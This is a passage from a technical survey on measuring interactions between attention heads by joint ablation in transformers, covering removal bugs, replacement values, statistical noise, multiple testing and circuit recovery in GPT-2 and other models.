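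CoAx needs a primary set, but the set need not be complete. Removing only the name-mover with the largest effect gave an AUC of 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who knew none of the name-movers could try every head as the primary in turn, which takes the same runs as a full joint-removal matrix. The row for the strongest name-mover would rank the backups well, but the researcher would still have to identify that row among the 144.

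## False entries from noise, replacement values and faulty code

A researcher can define an interaction correctly and still compute the wrong number for it. The code may remove something other than the intended head, or the replacement value may itself disrupt the model. A matrix with thousands of entries will also contain some large ones by chance, even if no heads interact.

### Removing the wrong slice

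In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers at every token position. The attention layer joins the numbers from its 12 heads into a list of 768, then multiplies this list by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Because the two lists have the same length, code that sets the first 64 entries to zero runs on either without an error. The code removes the first head if it is applied before the output matrix, but it removes part of every head's contribution if it is applied afterwards, because the matrix has mixed the heads' outputs.

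Suppose a layer has two heads, which produce 3 and 1, and its output matrix turns them into their sum and their difference:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | 4 | 2 |
| First head removed | 1 | −1 |
| First output set to zero | 0 | 2 |
| Both heads removed, or both outputs set to zero | 0 | 0 |

The faulty method gives the wrong answer for one head but the right answer for the whole layer, so a test that removes every head at once would not reveal the mistake.

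In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in an existing program and measured its effect. The test used GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model receives four common words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the correlation between the damage from faulty removal and the damage from correct removal was 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five.

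The correct method changes the input to the output projection. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) does this with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point inside the model, and zeroes only the chosen head's slice. Huang's code also tests that the hook leaves all other slices unchanged and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

A response matrix can also be wrong because the researcher recorded the later head's output incorrectly. Recording a slice after the projection makes heads in the same layer seem to respond to each other, which is impossible in GPT-2. A non-zero response within a layer is therefore a useful sign of this bug.

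### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying questions correctly and none of the arithmetic questions, which asked for sums of numbers up to 20. Removing a head therefore could not lower accuracy on the arithmetic task. On the copying task, removing an important head could leave the top answer unchanged. Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer instead, because it still varies in both cases.

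A floor can also create a false interaction. Suppose the margin of the right answer is 3 and two heads each contribute 4 to it. Removing either head makes the answer wrong, and removing both can't lower accuracy any further. Each of the three removals therefore reduces accuracy by 1, so the interaction is −1, as in an AND gate, even though the heads' effects on the logits are additive. Log-probability avoids the floor but, unlike the margin, is not linear in the logits.

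The same problem makes some null results uninformative. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested three ways of intervening on heads in six models, and 14 of the 18 results were significant after correction for multiple tests. Two of the four non-significant results came from Qwen3-8B, where the behaviour already occurred at the maximum rate.

### Comparing against other heads

Removing almost any head does some damage, so a head's effect should be compared with the effect of removing random heads. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them again on 100 others. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either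 kind matched the chosen five.

The heads did less well in the next comparison, which tested whether they matter specifically for copying. Huang subtracted the damage that removing them did to arithmetic from the damage it did to copying. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets did at least as well. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 and the share of random sets doing at least as well rose to 27%. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them may disrupt much of what the model does. The heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test, but that does not make up for the weak result in GPT-2 small.

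### What the replacement value changes

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much a published result depends on the details of removal. Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the IOI margin remains when researchers replace everything outside the circuit, and Miller and colleagues recalculated that share.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
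|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampled outputs instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Replace outputs at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
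| Calculate the average output from more sentences | Higher |
| Average each sentence's percentage instead of dividing the average margins | Substantially higher |

These tests replace most of the model at once, so the results of removing two heads should be less sensitive to such choices. But the example shows that a score can change a lot while the model and task stay the same.

Some of the disagreement arises because different kinds of removal measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero removal destroys it, so the connection seems essential. Three automatic methods that had appeared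 to miss part of the correct circuit recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined that circuit using the same kind of removal as the methods.

Large effects may be more robust to a change of replacement value than small ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6 points when they were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a small advantage for circuits on the band of inputs used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model with resampling but in none with averages. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it changed direction.

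Interactions are probably more sensitive to the replacement value than single effects are. If the model's output is a smooth, curved function of the heads' outputs, a replacement that moves both heads' outputs twice as far would double the linear part of the damage from removing each head alone but roughly quadruple the interaction. The replacement value also affects rankings. Gong and colleagues' single-removal ranking scores 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, although their conditional ranking changes much less.

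### States the model does not normally reach

A replacement value can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across several kinds of intervention. It may be harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later components. But it can also activate pathways that play no role in normal use, and the experiment then measures a mechanism that the intervention created the conditions for.

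*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates test cases for methods that detect when an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason. It makes a small edit to a pretrained model, adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know which interventions succeed this way.

One practical check is to measure how far a replacement lies from a component's usual outputs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records each component's mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on normal inputs and gives a replacement $a$ the distance

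$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

The check flags distances above 2 by default. This is too strict for a whole head, because a typical normal output in 64 dimensions has a distance of about 8. The check also gives the average output a distance of zero, even if no text produces that output. Because it examines one component at a time, it can miss a pair of outputs that are each ordinary but never occur together.

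### Choosing the least damaging constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. It deletes information that the head supplied about the input, and it can also insert false or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the head. To reduce spoofing, they replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

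$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on text $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two predictions. The search for $a^*$ uses gradient descent, starting from the head's average output.

No replacement chosen independently of the text can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants that each do at least as much damage. The best constant contains no information about the text, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or unrelated resampled outputs must be spoofing.

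On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero removal, 33.0% as much as mean removal and 17.7% as much as resampling. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking obtained by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.590 for zero removal and 0.825 for mean removal.

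These results support the method for single components, but with pairs, the best constant for head $i$ may change when head $j$ is missing. If a researcher searches again for the best pair of constants, the joint damage can only fall, which lowers the measured interaction. The single and joint runs then also use different replacements. Keeping the constants from the single removals avoids both problems, though the joint removal may then include some avoidable damage.

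### Noise in a difference of four runs

Let $y_0$ be the average output score in the intact model, $y_i$ and $y_j$ the scores without each head, and $y_{ij}$ the score without both. The interaction is then

$$I(i, j) = y_i + y_j - y_{ij} - y_0.$$

If the four scores have independent errors with the same standard error $s$, their variances add up to $4s^2$, so the interaction has a standard error of $2s$. Halving it would take four times as many prompts. Using the same prompts in all four runs is much more efficient, as in this made-up example:

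| Prompt | $y_0$ | $y_i$ | $y_j$ | $y_{ij}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The margins vary widely, but the interaction is close to 0.5 on every prompt. If the researcher took the intact score from A, the two single removals from B and the joint removal from C, the result would be $1.7 + 1.6 - 2.3 - 5.0 = -4.0$.

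Resampled replacements can also add noise. If head $i$ receives one donor output when removed alone and a different one when removed with $j$, the measured interaction includes the effect of that difference. Replacing outputs with zeros or fixed averages avoids this noise.

Aghilar and colleagues call the shared approach diamond sampling and give an exact condition for when it helps. Sharing reduces the variance if

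$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{Cov}(y_0, y_i) + \mathrm{Cov}(y_0, y_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_{ij}) + \mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_{ij})\\
&\qquad > \mathrm{Cov}(y_0, y_{ij}) + \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j),
\end{aligned}$$

where each covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together from one draw to the next. The left side contains the pairs of runs that differ by one head, and these covariances reduce the noise because the two scores have opposite signs in the interaction. The right side contains the pairs that differ by two heads, whose scores have the same sign, so errors they share add up. There are four terms on the left and two on the right, so the condition holds even if all six are equal, as long as they are positive. The variance falls by twice the difference between the two sides, divided by the number of draws.

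The condition held for all 45 pairs among the ten IOI heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied. Sharing reduced the variance by a factor of between 108 and 9,807, with a median of 886. These figures do not predict the benefit for an ordinary joint-removal matrix, because the experiment used fixed averages as replacements and mainly shared the choice of which other heads were missing. In an ordinary matrix no other heads are missing, so the benefit has to come from sharing prompts and any resampled outputs. The condition failed in the parity example, where sharing increased the variance by about 15%.

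### Thousands of tests at once

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. If no heads interacted, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about $0.05 \times 10{,}296 = 515$ false positives. The largest entry in the matrix would typically be around four standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if someone reported that pair alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false positive stays below 5%. For this matrix, an entry would have to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

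$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{10{,}296},$$

then reports the first $k$ pairs. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), which includes experiments on removing heads, applied this correction to 95 tests, and 63 remained significant.

The score with head $i$ removed is used to calculate all 143 interactions that involve $i$, so an error in it shifts every entry in that head's row and column of the joint-removal matrix by the same amount. Head $i$ would then appear to interact with every other head. An error in the intact model's score shifts every entry in the matrix.

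These corrections protect only against chance. Rescaling gives many pairs a small interaction, and with enough prompts almost all of these interactions would become statistically significant. Judging whether an entry is large enough to matter requires comparing it with the entries for other pairs.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

More prompts give a more precise average, but the average may describe few individual cases. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 separate tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for heads that seemed well repaired on average. For two of the heads, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit after the head was removed.

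An interaction could vary in the same way, and opposite values on different tokens would cancel in the matrix entry, as in the parity example. Repeating a removal with the same text and replacement gives the same result, so this variation is not measurement error. A researcher should therefore report the spread as well as the average and look for features of the text that predict the sign.

The measured effects of single connections also vary between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of replacing each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, which is manageable for one average but makes small differences between averages harder to detect.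 With gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between pairs of MLP neurons, using the same formula as for heads, and concluded that they were noisy rather than coherent. On each of 16 prompts, it compared the sum of the interactions with the part of the joint effect that single removals did not explain. The correlation was 0.20 in one model and 0.18 in another. But with only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.63, so the data are also compatible with a fairly strong relation.

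Expressing scores as ratios makes the variation look worse. Miller and colleagues found a few IOI sentences on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes most such extremes to the fact that the score is divided by the size of the model's own effect. When that effect is near zero, even a small error produces a huge percentage.

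Wu and colleagues also found that models use different circuits for different sentence templates. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues found smaller changes from paraphrasing, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how much the wording changes. Still, changing only the names in the old templates is a weak test of whether an interaction is general.

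### Measuring one pair

The following procedure measures the interaction between head $i$ and a later head $j$, and checks for the errors described above.

1. Choose the output score and the replacement method in advance. For IOI, use the margin in logits. Set aside some prompts, including whole templates, for the last step.
2. Put the hook on the input to the output projection. Check on one prompt that it changes only the chosen head's numbers, that the projection's output changes by exactly the difference between the head's old and new contributions, and that taking the hook away restores the original logits.
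3. Run every prompt four times: intact, without $i$, without $j$ and without both. Use the same replacement for each head in the single and joint runs. With resampling, repeat this for several donor texts. Calculate the interaction separately for each prompt, then report the average, its standard error and the spread.
4. Repeat the four runs with every normalisation divisor frozen at its value from the intact run. The difference between the two results is the part that depends on rescaling.
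5. Remove $i$ again with the divisors and all the components between the two heads frozen, and record the change in $j$'s output. If there is no change, the interaction is not evidence that $j$ reads $i$ directly.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for random pairs from the same two layers whose single removals do about as much damage as those of $i$ and $j$. In GPT-2 small, two layers contain only 121 pairs that avoid both heads, and fewer after matching for damage. Even if the chosen pair beats all 121, the p-value is $1/122$, or about 0.008. That is good evidence for a pair chosen beforehand, but not for the best of 10,296.
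7. Repeat the measurement on the prompts set aside in step 1, and again with a second replacement method. If the pair came from a search through the whole matrix, use only the new prompts to estimate the size of its interaction, because the search favours pairs that chance has made look larger. If the sign differs between templates or replacement methods, report the results separately instead of averaging them.

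## Recovering circuit structure from a matrix

To turn a matrix into a proposed circuit, a researcher sorts the heads by layer, groups those with similar rows, and tests each group by removing all of its heads at once. The evidence for the full procedure is piecemeal because studies that build the matrix from removals have mostly chosen and labelled the heads in advance, while studies that group heads automatically have mostly built the matrix from weights or attention patterns.

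### From rows to groups

Suppose heads A and B are in one layer and head C is in a later one. C adds 1 to the score if it receives input from both A and B, 0.8 if it receives input from only one, and nothing otherwise. Head D adds 0.5 regardless of the others. Removing A or B alone costs 0.2, and removing both costs 1. Removing C also costs 1, and removing A, B or both along with it adds no further damage. The joint-removal matrix is:

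| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | +0.6 | – | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | – | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A and B interact in the same way with C and D, which suggests that they do the same job. The positive entry between them means that either can do most of that job alone. Their entries with C are small because, when one is missing, the other keeps C working. If the researcher treats A and B as a single unit, the interaction between that unit and C is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so C depends on them completely. It is therefore worth recomputing the other entries with each block of substitutes treated as one unit. The response matrix then gives the direction of the interactions.

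Most patterns have more than one possible explanation:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Block of positive joint-removal entries | The heads can replace each other | One head harms the task and depends on another, or the entries come from rescaling |
| Block of negative joint-removal entries | The task needs all the heads, in a chain or as inputs to the same later component | The score has reached a floor |
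| Response entries from each head to the later ones | The heads form a chain | Some entries are cascades between heads with no direct link |
| Row of zeros in the joint-removal matrix | The head does nothing for the task, or contributes independently | The head has at least two substitutes |
| Row with entries almost everywhere | Many heads depend on this one | The run without this head contains an error, or the entries come from rescaling |

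Algorithms such as spectral clustering can group the heads, but they usually require nonnegative similarities. Taking absolute values makes the similarities nonnegative, but it can put heads that can replace each other in the same group as heads that depend on each other. In the example, it would group A, B and C together. Comparing whole rows of the matrix, with their signs kept, avoids this.

To test a group, the researcher removes it on new prompts and does the same with random groups that have as many heads in each layer. The matrix also predicts the result. If only pairs interact, the damage from removing a set $S$ is

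$$d(S) = \sum_{i \in S} d(i) + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S\\ i<j}} I(i, j).$$

If any one of three heads is enough on its own, this formula predicts that removing all three does 0 damage, but the true damage is 1. A large gap between the predicted and measured damage means that pairwise measurements don't capture part of the group's structure. Even if a group passes both tests, finding out which heads read the output of which others requires path patching or a similar method.

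### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from GPT-2 small: the three name-movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They ran the model with each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads present, replacing each missing head's output with its average over 30 sentences with unrelated names. For each subset, they measured the IOI margin on 30 ordinary prompts. Repeating this for five random selections of prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

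Let $g(i \mid C)$ be the increase in the margin from restoring head $i$ when only the heads in $C$, out of the ten, are already present. The unique, redundant and synergistic scores described with the parity example come from each head's smallest gain, its gain when restored alone and its largest gain.

For a pair, the starting point is the gain from restoring both heads minus the two separate gains:

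$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = g(ij \mid C) - g(i \mid C) - g(j \mid C).$$

Pair synergy is the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}$ over the 256 possible sets $C$, and pair redundancy is the size of the most negative value. When $C$ contains all eight other heads, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the ordinary joint-removal interaction with its sign reversed. The values for the other 255 sets have no counterpart in a joint-removal matrix. A pair can score highly on both measures if it is synergistic for one set and redundant for another.

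The table gives the average pair scores by role, including those from a larger version of the experiment with 26 heads:

| Roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
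| Previous-token and induction | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| S-inhibition and name-mover | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Induction and name-mover | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Duplicate-token and name-mover | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Previous-token and name-mover | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
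| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Much of the ten-head result fits the circuit found by path patching. The strongest synergy is between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads that read from it, and the previous-token head is synergistic with the induction head it feeds. The strongest redundancy is between the duplicate-token and induction heads, which both signal that a name has occurred before. The result is less clear for the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers, which is central to the circuit but shows only slightly more synergy than redundancy.

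With ten heads, synergy exceeds redundancy for both name-movers and S-inhibition heads. This contradicts the paper's captions, which describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, and its appendix, which treats that redundancy as a confirmed prediction. The main text also describes the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic. With 26 heads, redundancy exceeds synergy, but only by 0.033 and 0.010. The paper also describes heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. But this pair belongs to the induction and S-inhibition group, where the average difference is 0.380, so at least one other pair in that group must score higher.

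Three heads look unimportant alone but raise the margin substantially in some combinations. Restoring head 10.0 while the other nine are missing lowers the margin by 0.235, but restoring it in its best context raises the margin by 0.783. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 also lower the margin slightly when restored alone (by 0.052 and 0.020), but raise it by up to 0.534 and 0.441 in other contexts. One would expect this if the heads work in a chain, because a name-mover has little to steer it towards "Mary" without S-inhibition heads, and the previous-token head needs an induction head to use its output.

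Wang and colleagues found all three such heads by patching one sender at a time in an otherwise normal run. Aghilar and colleagues' conclusion that testing heads singly cannot isolate them is therefore true when the other nine are missing, but not in general.

Restoring head 9.6 in its least favourable context lowers the margin by 1.214. The paper attributes this to a role as a backup or "anti-name-mover", but 9.6 is one of the three main name-movers, which makes the result harder to explain.

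### Extending the matrix to 26 heads

The larger experiment covers all 325 pairs of 26 heads. The heads are the published circuit's, except that 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replace 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. Synergy exceeds redundancy in 204 pairs and redundancy exceeds synergy in 121, compared with 35 and 10 in the smaller experiment. Running all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads would take more than two years at the speed of the first experiment, so the scores presumably come from a sample of subsets and may miss the most extreme contexts.

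Redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.877 on average in the large block between the negative name-movers and the S-inhibition heads. The labels need care here because neither type of head can do the other's job. A better explanation, given earlier for heads 8.6 and 10.7, is that removing an S-inhibition head reduces the harm done by a negative name-mover.

The individual scores also depend on which heads the researcher includes. Restoring head 8.6 alone raises the margin by 0.467 when nine others are missing, but by only 0.017 when 25 are missing. Negative name-mover 10.7, which normally lowers the margin, raises it by 1.052 when restored while the other 25 are missing.

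Aghilar and colleagues selected the ten heads to cover five known roles and averaged the pair scores by role. Swapping in other heads with the same roles left the ranking of roles nearly unchanged. The experiment therefore tests whether known groups interact as expected, not whether someone with only the matrix could have found the groups.

### A matrix from a particle-physics model

Rai and Ganguly give a complete joint-removal matrix for six heads of their particle classifier, which separates jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones. They chose the six by zeroing each of the 16 heads in the model's four particle-attention layers, one at a time. They measure damage as the fall in the model's log-odds for a top quark.

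The four pairs within a layer have by far the largest interactions. The paper treats these as two clusters of redundant heads, one in each of the first two layers, and supports this with the similarity of the heads' average outputs (cosines from 0.81 to 0.95). The paper lists the sum of the single damages for each pair, from which one can work out the damage for each head:

| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both heads | Interaction |
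|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.512 | 0.732 | 0.732 | −1.512 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.498 | 0.738 | 0.738 | −1.498 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.498 | 0.638 | 0.638 | −1.498 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.638 | −0.738 |

In all four cases, the joint damage equals the damage from removing the second head alone. If these measurements were correct, removing heads 0.1 and 0.2 together would do half the damage of removing 0.1 alone, and the other pairs would happen to follow the same exact pattern. A programming error is more likely. If the code allowed only one removal per layer, the second would overwrite the first. The head that determines the result is also always the one ranked later in the paper's order of importance, which is what we would expect if the code processed the heads in that order. The clusters and the −1.512 entry are therefore probably not evidence about the model.

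The 11 entries between layers do not have this pattern. They range from −0.441 to +0.020, and the most negative are between head 0.1 and the four later heads. Rai and Ganguly attribute these to compensation for the loss of 0.1, but negative entries are more consistent with the later heads depending on its output.

Their patching experiment supports this explanation. They ran the model on altered jets, restored one head's original output and measured how far each later head's output moved. Restoring head 0.1 moved the later heads' outputs by 1.19 to 1.45, while restoring head 0.2 moved them by 0.85 to 0.90. However, head 0.2 has almost no joint-removal interaction with most of the same heads, so a sizeable change in a later head's output does not necessarily affect the classification. The similar responses to head 0.2 might reflect a general disturbance of the stream more than specific connections.

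To test the six heads as a circuit, Rai and Ganguly removed the other ten. The AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953, while keeping random sets of six heads gave an average of 0.869. Eight of 200 random sets did at least as well as the chosen six. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would. The test supports the choice of heads over a typical random set, but it does not check the proposed clusters within the circuit.

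### Six pairs in the sycophancy study

*Gotta Catch them all* removed pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that instruct the model to play someone who agrees with others to preserve warmth and harmony. It divides six heads into a cooperative group (22.3, 22.9 and 26.6) and a group of backups (18.5, 22.10 and 22.11), based on these results:

| Pair | Joint damage (KL) | Sum of single damages | Reported ratio | Paper's label |
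|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.426 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.277 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 | Strongly redundant |

In each of the three "redundant" pairs, removing both heads does less damage than removing one of them alone. For example, removing head 22.11 alone gives a KL divergence of 0.011, but removing 22.10 as well reduces it to 0.004. If the heads were backups for each other, the second removal should have increased the divergence. The two heads in each pair more likely push the logits in partly opposite directions.

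The high ratios are not good evidence of cooperation either. When the ratio is computed from KL divergences, two heads that do not interact can have any ratio from 0 to about 2, depending on whether their effects on the logits oppose or reinforce each other. All six ratios are in this range.

The proposed groups also depend on pairs the study didn't test. It never removed 18.5 together with 22.10 or 22.11, the other members of 18.5's supposed backup group. The low joint damage came from removing 18.5 with 22.3 and 22.9, which belong to the cooperative group. The study measured only six of the matrix's 15 possible entries, too few to compare the heads' rows.

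These removal matrices cover small parts of a model. The larger IOI experiment covers 325 pairs, about 3% of the 10,296 in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues' pairwise calculation covers 423, but only pairs that include one of the three name-movers. In six models of that size, He and colleagues tested every pair of heads, but their donor-prompt test does not measure joint damage.

### A map from the weights

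It is much easier to cover a whole model without removing anything. For *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang scored every possible connection between heads in GPT-2 small from their weights. If $W$ is the matrix with which one head writes and $R$ the matrix with which a later head reads, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the two heads' strongest directions match. Each pair has separate scores for the later head's query, key and value.

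Comparing the scores with chance does not narrow down the connections much, because $C^2$ would average $1/768$ with random orientations and 47% of the connections are at least two standard deviations above that. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates. An algorithm that looks for groups with unusually many internal links then divided the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers.

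In each of ten runs, the algorithm put all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads, and two of the three IOI name-movers, in one community of 30 heads. In the map, previous-token head 4.11 is also the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head. Path patching found a link of the same kind on the IOI task, and this agreement is good evidence that weights alone can reveal real connections. But the name-movers are split between communities, so a community does not necessarily match the circuit for one task.

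To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The improvement in the model's predictions on the copy measures how well it can repeat earlier text. Replacing the outputs of the community's 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random sets of heads matched in size and layers. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the community seems to include other heads that matter for copying. A stricter control for that conclusion would be to replace the five induction heads along with 25 random heads.

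The result held in tests on six models, although in the larger ones a community can include more than half of a layer's heads. Wang tested only this community in GPT-2 small, because its function was already known. Whether the other four correspond to functions is an open question.

### Groups from attention patterns

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) built a matrix from the heads' attention weights. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu found the largest attention weight each head gave to any token and recorded whether it was above or below that head's median. Xu then used regressions to predict each head's state from the states of all the others, and filled the matrix with the coefficients. An entry measures whether two heads tend to have high maximum attention weights on the same texts, after accounting for the other heads.

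Xu used spectral clustering on the absolute values, then tested one cluster from each matrix by setting its heads' outputs to zero, a step Xu calls closure. A cluster passes if removing it raises the loss, lowers accuracy and lowers the correct token's logit, and if the effect stands out from those of five random sets of the same size. Xu used known types of heads to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the search was not completely blind.

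| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic copying | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic copying | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural text, 637 selected texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | Fail |
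| OLMoE, natural text, other 1,363 texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | Fail |

The strongest pass is OLMo 1B on natural text, where accuracy also fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. Its loss result is 36 standard deviations from the random average, but this figure overstates the evidence because the standard deviation comes from only five random sets that happened to give similar results. Even if the chosen cluster beats all five, a rank test gives a p-value no lower than $1/6$. The cluster is also entirely in the first two layers, while the random sets for natural text seem to come from the whole model. Removing early heads may do more damage, so controls from the same two layers would have been a fairer comparison.

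The copying tests are also weak because OLMo 1B gave the right answer on only 1% of the synthetic texts before any removal, so it had little copying ability to lose. The five removed heads are all in the first layer, and removing them raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer. This suggests that the five heads account for most of the layer's effect on these texts, but not that they form a copying circuit.

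Removing the cluster of heads from Pythia 1B lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 on natural text but barely changed the loss. Xu attributes this to later parts of the model compensating for the missing heads. But the loss depends on the correct logit relative to the others, so the same result would occur if the competing logits also fell. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the cluster matters.

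OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many MLPs in a layer. On natural text, the clusters did not match the known head types at first. Xu suspected that differences in routing were obscuring the structure, so he divided the texts into four groups by routing and built a matrix for each. In one group, agreement with the known types rose from 0.006 to 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten random divisions gave at most 0.151.

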